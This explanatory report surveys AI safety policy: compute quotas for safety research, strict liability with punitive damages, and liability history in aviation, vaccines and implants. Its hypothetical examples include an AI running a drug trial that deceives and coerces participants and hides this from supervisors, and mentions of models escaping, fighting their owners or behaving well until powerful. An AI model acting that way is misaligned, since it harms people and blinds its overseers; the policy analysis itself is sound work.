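In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people, and it formed a Superalignment team to do the work. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company never delivered. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

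OpenAI's promise of compute was too vague for anyone to prove that the company had broken it. One of Fortune's sources said the company never settled whether the promise meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' policies, notes that OpenAI did not define how to measure or verify the compute. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a field of research rather than to one team, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

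Even if OpenAI had delivered the full 20 percent, it would soon have been a small share of the company's compute, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant chips already in use, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 2 percent of the 2025 total. A legal requirement would need to apply to each year's spending to avoid the same decline.

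More recently, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels from a single week, and that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor metrics such as this one.

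### How much delay a fixed share causes

Suppose a developer has a fixed R&D budget and spends all of it on capability research. A rule requiring it to spend one-third on safety would leave two-thirds of the compute for capability research. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the developer would reach any given level of it about three and a half months later (ln 1.5 / ln 4 of a year). A 50 percent tax on capability compute would have the same effect, because the rule requires $1 of safety research for every $2 of capability research.

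If the developer already spends a share s₀ on safety and the law raises it to s, the delay is:

**d = ln((1 − s₀) / (1 − s)) / ln(G)**

The table gives the delay in months at G = 4.

| Required safety share | Developer spending nothing on safety | Developer spending 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| One third | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The delay to more capable models would at first be shorter than this, because the effect of doing less research builds up gradually. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months at full speed to advance from automating programming to outperforming the best experts, while compute quadruples every year. Halving capability research from the start delays the end of that period by 4.1 months. By the same equations, cutting research by a third causes a delay of about 2.3 months, which would approach three and a half months over a much longer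 period.

The delay also depends on whether the rule covers researchers as well as chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. In this model, moving a third of the compute to safety would slow progress by 17 percent, and moving a third of the researchers as well would bring the slowdown to 33 percent.

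### Investors, customers or capability research

A developer could avoid cutting its capability research by raising more money. If safety now takes 6 percent of its R&D budget, it would have to increase that budget by 41 percent to spend a third of it on safety while keeping capability spending the same. If Anthropic kept spending on compute at its third-quarter rate, with about 60 percent going to R&D as in 2025, the increase would cost about $10 billion a year. The company could cover this from its cash for some time, and the delay to its capability research would shrink towards zero.

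Even with extra money, a developer can't always buy chips quickly. Gan cites Anthropic's statement to investors that it commits to most of its compute well before using it. Until more data centres opened, a developer facing a sudden requirement would have to reassign chips it already had, and long contracts do not prevent that.

The developer could also take those chips from serving customers. Suppose it uses 60 percent of its compute for R&D and 40 percent for customers, and safety takes 6 percent of the R&D compute. If a rule required one-third of R&D compute to go to safety, the developer could leave capability research untouched only by cutting the customers' share to 15 percent, which would mean giving up much of its revenue. If the rule required 15 percent, the customers' share would fall only to 34 percent. Some developers might accept that, and the rule would then cause no delay.

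Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, and asks which harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. Slowing capability research also harms customers, because better models reach them later. In Gan's main scenario, the compute should come from customers if they can use all the chips that capability research frees up when it ends. The answer reverses when capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. On those figures, Gan would take the compute from capability research.

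A minimum for safety alone leaves this choice to the developer. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would restrict the choice, and a limit on capability research would remove it. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a developer cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and gives customers 51 percent. If total compute grows fourfold a year, this delays growth in capability compute by about ten months, roughly three times the delay from the one-third rule.

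Safety research might reduce risk without slowing anything. Gan's main scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. That figure is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. If safety's share of all compute rises from 5 to about 15 percent, with the extra compute taken from serving customers, the chance falls to 58 percent and every capability still arrives on its original date.

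### What counts as safety

Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous, but it also makes the model a better product. Bengio and colleagues' list includes honesty and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which also help to sell a model.

Any such overlap shortens the delay. In Gan's test, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. At that rate, a one-third rule would delay a developer that had spent nothing on safety by 2.7 months instead of 3.5. If the ratio were one half, the delay would be 1.6 months. Gan also finds that a regulator gains more from knowing whether safety work advances capability than from knowing whether safety research is unproductive.

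Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate the overlap. A company could move the engineers who reduce its chatbot's errors into a "reliability and safety" department without changing their work. It could also label some research as customer service, as it could under a tax on R&D compute. This would lower its reported R&D total and therefore the third it had to spend on safety.

Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) also accepts that some harmless work will count as capability research, because missing some capability research would be worse. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they want developers to be able to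 use their remaining compute for safety. Under the one-third rule, a strict definition would make it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but it would exclude much of the research that Bengio and colleagues wanted to fund.

It also matters whether the requirement is set in money or compute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the whole safety effort. A compute requirement could lead developers to run large experiments of little value just to reach the quota. A spending requirement would avoid that, but it would let them count salaries, offices and university grants, which take no chips away from capability research.

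### How inspectors could check

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its computing jobs, including who ran them and with what code and data. AI models and staff would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

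Dean and Larsen concede that this basic system would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their main worries include computing done outside the company and capability research recorded in the wrong category, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

Nuclear power offers a simpler model. American reactor operators must save money to dismantle their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates a minimum from the type and size of the reactor and adjusts it for the cost of labour, energy and waste disposal. Operators commonly pay into trust funds outside their control. They report the balance to the commission at least every two years, and annually when a plant is close to shutting down. The commission's staff compare the balance with the minimum and can require the operator to make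 up any shortfall.

Inspectors of these funds mainly need to check an account balance against a known sum, whereas inspectors of safety spending would have to judge what each project was for. A government could avoid that judgement by making developers pay into a separate fund for outside safety researchers. This would stop developers from relabelling their own work as safety research, but the payment would effectively be a tax. The outside researchers might also lack access to the unreleased models they most needed to study.

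### The White House accord

American companies have accepted a much smaller obligation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

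Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The direct cost is probably small too. If the team and the auditor cost $200 million a year, they would equal less than 1 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Cutting R&D compute spending by the full amount would delay the company by about two days.

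An auditor's findings could cause a much longer delay by persuading a board to postpone a release. Anthropic has told investors that it has already delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep pace. But, as Gan notes, the accord does not require any particular amount of compute for safety research, so a company could meet every deadline without moving any chips from capability research to safety.

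## Gabriel Weil's plan for strict liability and punitive damages

A compute tax costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would instead charge each developer for the danger it creates, using tort law, which lets people sue over accidents and other wrongs besides broken contracts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. When an incident could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages (money beyond compensation) based on the catastrophe's expected cost.

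Weil wants his plan to make developers careful. He accepts that this will sometimes slow them down, but he doesn't treat delay as a goal in itself.

### Where American law stands

Most American accident law rests on negligence, so a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the injurer failed to take. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, from AXRP, Weil points out that a court asks whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. It would similarly ask how a developer tested its model, but not whether the developer should have built the model at all. When nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a victim may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

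Product liability may not help much, although it looks stricter. State courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service, and a victim who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting. Weil thinks judges could add advanced AI to the list without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to do so unless someone persuades them that the danger is real. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence suits can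 still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) agrees that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and would keep it as the main rule. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even if all it did was build a model that teaches well. Developers might respond by withholding useful abilities. Ramakrishnan would instead make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly defective behaviour.

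*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different kinds of AI harm. That could leave room for strict liability in the most dangerous cases, which Weil cares about most.

### Pricing a catastrophe that didn't happen

Strict liability alone can't make a developer pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for incidents that people survive.

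In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which comes to $10 million in ordinary compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

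Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

**S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)**

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected cost of all harm too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. E_P is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes steps that reduce this kind of injury by 1 percent, and E_A is the average of that percentage over all compensable injuries the system might cause.

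Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. The expected cost of the catastrophe, N, is then $100 million. The model also has a 1 percent chance of causing a related incident with $10 million of ordinary harm, so the expected compensable harm is $100,000. If the incident happens, the victims' actual losses are 100 times that amount. If the last fraction is 1, the punitive award is 100 × $100 million, or $10 billion. A 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $100 million on average, which equals N.

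The drug trial example leaves out this last step. Its $2 billion award is large enough only if such an incident was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the right award would be $20 billion. Weil's post has the same ambiguity, because it defines C_T as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has done.

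### Polinsky and Shavell's rule, and foom liability

Weil builds on an older rule from the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, under which courts should raise damages to make up for harm that injurers would otherwise not pay for. If only one victim in four sues successfully, for example, each successful victim should collect four times their loss.

Catastrophe is an extreme case because a developer that causes one will never pay in full. In the $100 trillion example, the model's total expected harm is $100.1 million, of which victims could recover only $100,000, or about 0.1 percent. Dividing the incident's $10 million of ordinary harm by that share gives just over $10 billion, the same total as Weil's formula.

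Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a cruder version in 2023. He was responding to fears of "foom", in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. His formula for damages is:

**D = (M + H) × F^N**

In this formula, H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that legislators would choose, and N is the number of warning signs present, out of eight: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent supervisors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others. If M is $1 million and F is 3, a developer whose system caused $10 million of harm would pay $11 million with no warning signs, $891 million with four and about $72 billion with all eight.

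Hanson wanted a fixed formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that many of the eight signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty to argue about, and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. He would accept a fixed formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well enough, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

### Firms that can't pay

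In 1986, Shavell explained why the threat of damages stops working on firms that can't pay them. In the earlier example, $4 million of tests would halve a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the tests would cut expected damages by $5 million for a developer that can pay in full, but by only $3 million for one with $6 billion, so the second developer won't run them. Raising the damages to $100 billion wouldn't change its decision, because it can still lose at most $6 billion.

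Negligence can work better for such a firm. If a court would accept the tests as reasonable care, running them removes all of the developer's liability. That is worth $6 million to a firm with $6 billion, so it would pay the $4 million for the tests. In this example, a developer would run the tests under strict liability only if it had more than $8 billion, but under negligence it would run them if it had more than $4 billion. This advantage depends on the court knowing which tests to demand. Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks nobody knows which tests those are.

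Weil proposes punitive damages because a firm can't pay damages that exceed its assets, but they work only while the developer can pay the punitive award itself. He would also require liability insurance, though he understands that policies now tend to be capped at about $10 billion. That would cover about a thousand deaths at $10 million a life, the rough figure that American regulators use.

### Suing suppliers, investors and deployers

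Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one responsible party, which must then sue the others for their shares. According to Weil, most American states have some version of this rule, while other states let a victim collect from each defendant only that defendant's share. If one company trains a model, another customises it and a third deploys it, a victim could in principle sue all three. Strict liability would apply only to companies whose own part was abnormally dangerous, and the rest would pay only if they had been negligent.

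A cloud company might be liable too, if a court or legislature decided that renting out the chips was part of the dangerous activity. Suppose it rents chips to a developer for $10 billion a year, makes a gross profit of $2.4 billion, and faces a 1 percent chance each year that a court will award $500 billion in damages, of which the developer could pay $200 billion. The cloud company would have to pay the other $300 billion, so its expected cost would be $3 billion a year, more than its gross profit. A contract in which the developer promised to cover the loss wouldn't help, because the developer would be bankrupt.

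The cloud company could raise the rent by 30 percent to recover this cost. For a developer with a fixed budget and compute growing fourfold a year, that increase would cause a delay of about ten weeks. The cloud company could also inspect the developer's safety work, or refuse to deal with developers it thought reckless. Small developers would probably find it hardest to rent chips, since they have the least money to pay their own share. Google, which trains models on its own chips, wouldn't need a supplier's consent.

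Investors are harder to hold liable because shareholders can normally lose only the money they put in. Joint and several liability doesn't change that unless the law makes shareholders themselves liable. If the law did, a pension fund with a small stake in a developer could have to pay the whole award, and it would probably sell its shares. Developers would then have to pay more for capital or grow more slowly.

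Deployers such as hospitals and banks might stop using a model for risky work rather than accept unlimited liability. This would slow the use of AI first, and would slow research only as developers lost revenue. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), avoids these effects by making frontier developers jointly liable and exempting deployers and infrastructure providers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would also put the liability on developers alone, largely because they can reduce the risk most cheaply.

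### Malice and the constitutional limit

Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against a developer that had tried to be careful. Weil sees no good reason for this requirement if the purpose is deterrence, because damages can be too low to deter a harm whatever the injurer's state of mind. State legislatures or courts could abolish the requirement, but Weil thinks courts probably won't, since they have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule.

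The US Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. Weil's drug trial award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the $10 billion award in the other example is 1,000 times. If courts held the developer in that example to a ratio of nine, it would pay $90 million in punitive damages after an incident, or $900,000 on average, which is less than 1 percent of what Weil's plan requires.

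Larger ratios have some precedent. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, and the main opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil hopes a statute would help by giving developers clear notice of what they might owe, since fair notice is one of the Court's concerns.

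Such a statute may be difficult to pass. Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he has talked to are afraid of opposing the technology industry. He thinks it would be more likely to pass if politicians were already considering a ban or a pause, because making companies pay for harm would then look moderate.

### Juries and the price of extinction

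A jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or deployed the model, given the information the developer had or should have had. Weil expects each side to bring experts, who could test the model for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them. In the $100 trillion example, an expert's estimate of one in a million would support a $10 billion award, and an estimate of one in ten thousand would support $1 trillion.

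The cost of the catastrophe is just as uncertain. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. That is 800 times the figure in the example and would raise the award to $8 trillion. Existing law could produce a much lower figure, because almost every state bases damages for a death on what the victim suffered beforehand and what the survivors lost, and leaves out the value of the life to the person who died. Under a literal reading, the damages for a quick extinction would be zero, since the victims would not suffer beforehand and nobody would survive them. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but wants states to change the law.

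Trout, an independent researcher, argues that punitive damages would vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries' awards don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

This reply works only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. A developer that can pay at most $120 billion will pay $70 billion on average, which is $30 billion less than if every jury chose the right award.

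Weil also argues that every other policy requires some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. Trout would avoid juries by charging developers a fee based on a survey of experts before each training run, so they would pay even if no incident ever happened.

### Proving the cause

A victim must show that the model caused the injury and that the injury was foreseeable. Weil thinks causation is easier to show for AI than for climate change, because a particular system usually does the damage, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one power station. He asks courts to interpret foreseeability broadly. For example, a developer could have foreseen that its model might deceive people, even if it never imagined a deceptive drug trial.

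Liability still doesn't cover some important harms. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes an open-weight model and Chinese developers learn from it. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would make it pay. Under Weil's plan, a developer therefore pays nothing for the risk it imposes on everyone by speeding up the race between companies, although that risk is one of the main reasons people want to slow AI down.

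### Small incidents and missing warnings

A developer may find it cheaper to prevent small incidents than to make its model safe. Weil imagines that OpenAI finds dangerous behaviour in a new model before releasing it. The company could quickly train the model to stop showing that behaviour, which would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It could instead spend much more on retraining, or wait until researchers found a better method.

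In principle, Weil's formula keeps the quick fix from reducing what the developer expects to pay. If the fix halves the chance of an incident from 1 to 0.5 percent but leaves the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, the award doubles to $20 billion and the developer still expects to pay $100 million. The formula fails when the award is more than the developer can pay. If the fix cut the chance of an incident to 0.001 percent, the award would be $10 trillion. A developer that could pay only $1 trillion would then expect to pay $10 million, although the catastrophe would be no less likely.

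So the plan works only if the probability of such incidents is at least the expected cost of the catastrophe divided by the most the developer can pay. If the expected cost is $100 million and the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, the minimum probability is 0.01 percent. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage might never cause such an incident.

Weil accepts that his plan works badly if developers don't expect warning incidents. He adds that the incidents need not occur, because developers will try to prevent them from the start if a statute sets out the rule in advance and they believe incidents are likely. He also thinks that systems may reveal themselves by accident, for instance because their only goal is to finish one task and getting caught afterwards doesn't matter to that goal.

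### More care, later release or more secrecy

Because liability depends on risk, two developers with the same compute could owe very different amounts. The table shows how much liability might slow a developer that trains one model a year and spends $24 billion a year on R&D compute, roughly Anthropic's recent rate. It assumes that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a related incident has a 1 percent chance of happening. The delays also assume a fixed budget, fourfold annual growth, and liability that rises in proportion to R&D compute.

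| Chance of catastrophe | Punitive award | Delay if the developer can pay | Delay if it can pay only $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 billion | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | 11 days | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | 14 months | 3 months |

The plan therefore does least to deter the most dangerous developers. The developer in the last row could cut the risk of catastrophe in half and still face a $5 trillion award it couldn't pay, so it would have no financial reason to halve the risk.

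A developer could respond by investing in safety or postponing the release instead of buying less compute. In the third row, it expects to pay $10 billion, so a safety measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $5 billion. Such work might take chips away from capability research, but it might cause no delay. Weil would like a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait six months for better tools, if safety requires it. If waiting halved the risk in the third row, the developer would be better off waiting unless the model would bring in more than $5 billion of profit during those six months.

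Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the developer could use the unreleased model to build the next one. Weil's plan covers training as well as deployment, so the developer would still be liable if the model escaped or hurt an outsider. But a model with no outside users has fewer chances to cause the small incidents that lead to lawsuits.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else is well placed to discover. An internal report that put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would be a victim's best evidence. Weil's rule partly addresses this by counting what the developer should have known, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. But a jury would struggle to establish what an experiment would have shown if the developer never ran it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government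 or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate their risks.

Estimates of the total delay are guesses. *Foom Liability*, a blog post about Hanson's proposal, imagines an international agreement that requires the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It gives a 5 percent chance that the agreement becomes a permanent ban on human-level AI, a 55 percent chance of a leaky ban that gains one to five years, and a 10 percent chance of a delay of a year or two with more safety research. It also gives a 10 percent chance that the rule mainly shuts out small companies and a 20 percent chance that it has little effect. Most of the delay in these scenarios comes from insurers refusing to sell policies or developers putting off training large models that would need one.

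## Light aircraft, vaccines and implants under heavy liability

No court has tried Weil's plan, but ordinary American product liability has put heavy pressure on whole industries. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and other courts soon followed. By the mid-1980s companies were stopping production of small aircraft and childhood vaccines, and in the 1990s suppliers stopped selling materials for medical implants. Congress then limited liability in each industry, so economists can study the effects of both the lawsuits and the limits.

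### Light aircraft

General aviation covers all civil flying except scheduled airline flights. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By the end of 1986, Cessna and Beech had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston aircraft, the kind that private pilots usually fly.

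The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. A study for their trade association found that the industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three main makers of single-engine piston aircraft said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built. The average price of a new one was about $112,000 in 1990.

Those figures are higher than what liability added to the cost of building one more aircraft. Crash victims could sue over any aircraft still flying, and Cessna and Piper had been making them since 1927. Much of the liability cost came from these older aircraft, and a maker owed it whether or not it built new ones. As sales fell, makers had fewer new aircraft to spread the cost over. AIN's *Remembering GARA 30 Years Later* (2024) puts shipments in the mid-1980s at about 2,500 a year, so $210 million works out to $84,000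 per aircraft. At 1978 production levels, it would have been less than $12,000. Liability for past products therefore works much like a fixed fee, although each new aircraft did expose its maker to decades of future claims.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90 percent fall in light aircraft sales to rising liability costs. That leaves very little room for other causes, but GAO's panel of experts named several, including recessions, higher fuel prices, the repeal of a tax credit and competition from other hobbies. Buyers could also choose from thousands of cheaper used aircraft that would fly for decades. The panel thought liability had played a large role but did not estimate how large.

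The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred suits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) calculates that owners of 65 percent of the fleet immediately lost the right to sue the manufacturer. One large maker told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna resumed piston production in 1996, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000.

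A booming economy helped, as did a new trend of companies buying shares in business jets. The average price of a new piston aircraft still rose by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because makers were selling more advanced models. Production also didn't return to its old level. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* reports that 3,230 aeroplanes were delivered that year, which would be less than a fifth of the 1978 figure even if American factories had built them all. Either liability was only part of the problem, or a long slump did damage that the law couldn't undo.

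Losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced the chance of an accident by about 13.6 percent, according to the published version of a study by Helland and Tabarrok (described by Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, 2013). The study used records from 1982 to 2003 to compare aircraft past the 18-year liability limit with similar ones still under it. Manufacturers could no longer change the design of an aircraft that old, so the comparison isolates the effect of owners' and pilots' behavior. Owners flew less, particularly at night, and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

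This doesn't show that manufacturers would build safe aircraft without liability, since they remained liable for each aircraft's first 18 years. But heavy liability also reduced safety in one way, because people bought fewer new aircraft and the fleet aged. Nelson and Drews estimate that this ageing raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000.

### Childhood vaccines

Many of the vaccine suits concerned the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP). Kim, Demir and colleagues report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (2023) that suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes the public health physician Alan Hinman, who put the amount claimed in 1984 at $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that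 year's DTP sales. The makers had to defend themselves against these claims whether or not courts awarded the money.

Lederle, one of those makers, passed on much of the cost. It told a congressional hearing that liability took 30 to 40 percent of its sales, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported. A dose that cost 20 cents to make sold for $2.80, and the price had risen by 2,000 percent in two years. By 1986 the price had reached $11.40. Only two companies still made DTP vaccine, and there was only one maker each of polio vaccine and of the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million children without proper immunisation against polio and the three diseases that DTP vaccine covers.

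Lawsuits may not explain all the departures. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) finds that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality tend to leave only one or a few producers of each vaccine. But the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that liability was deterring production, partly because court decisions had left makers unsure what they were liable for.

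The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most of these suits with a federal programme that compensates families for unavoidable injuries without requiring proof of fault. Families can still sue over injuries caused by a maker's negligence. A tax on each dose pays for the programme. It was initially $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for MMR and 29 cents for oral polio vaccine.

DTP prices rose by about 25 percent when the tax began in 1988, according to Pink Sheet, because Lederle only halved its own charge for liability and kept the remaining $2.62 until it could see lawsuits falling. New DTP suits fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and by November 1990 Lederle had cut its price to $5.41. With the tax, buyers paid $9.97, or 13 percent less than in 1986. But the price of Merck's MMR vaccine rose from $15.15 to $24.11, Pink Sheet reported, and the tax could account for at most half of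 that increase. Merck said it had no liability premium to remove because it had never added one.

Lederle's tax equaled 84 percent of the company's own price, yet Lederle stayed in the market and cut that price. A known charge that every competitor also paid was evidently easier to bear than lawsuits whose cost it couldn't predict. A fixed charge might therefore slow an industry less than uncertain liability with the same average cost.

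Kim and colleagues measured the act's effect on supply by comparing four vaccines it covered with about a dozen others between 1980 and 1995. Makers produced about 4 million more doses a year of each covered vaccine than the comparison predicts, mostly from the third year onwards. They found no clear effect on prices or on clinical trials of new vaccines. The increase in doses may be partly due to health officials, who began recommending a second MMR dose during the period. When the government instead paid for older people's flu and hepatitis B vaccines, production rose by up to 20 million doses a year and clinical trials also increased.

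### Medical implants

The clearest evidence that liability can slow innovation comes from lawsuits against DuPont, a supplier whose product was not at fault. Vitek, a maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from supplying about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

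DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants made up a tiny share of their revenue, so they lost almost nothing by leaving the market.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, model the decision to leave. Suppose that the keenest implant maker would pay $1 for a unit of material, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that the material costs almost nothing to make. If each unit brings an expected liability of l dollars, the supplier's most profitable price is:

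**p = (1 + l) / 2**

Without liability, the supplier charges 50 cents and sells to half of the possible buyers. At an expected liability of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and sells to 30 percent. Once expected liability reaches $1, the supplier can't make a profit at any price, so even careful implant makers lose their supply.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using 46,645 American patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of most of the lawsuits, so that the result would reflect the supply problem rather than those products' own failures. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, and the gap widened every year as more suppliers left.

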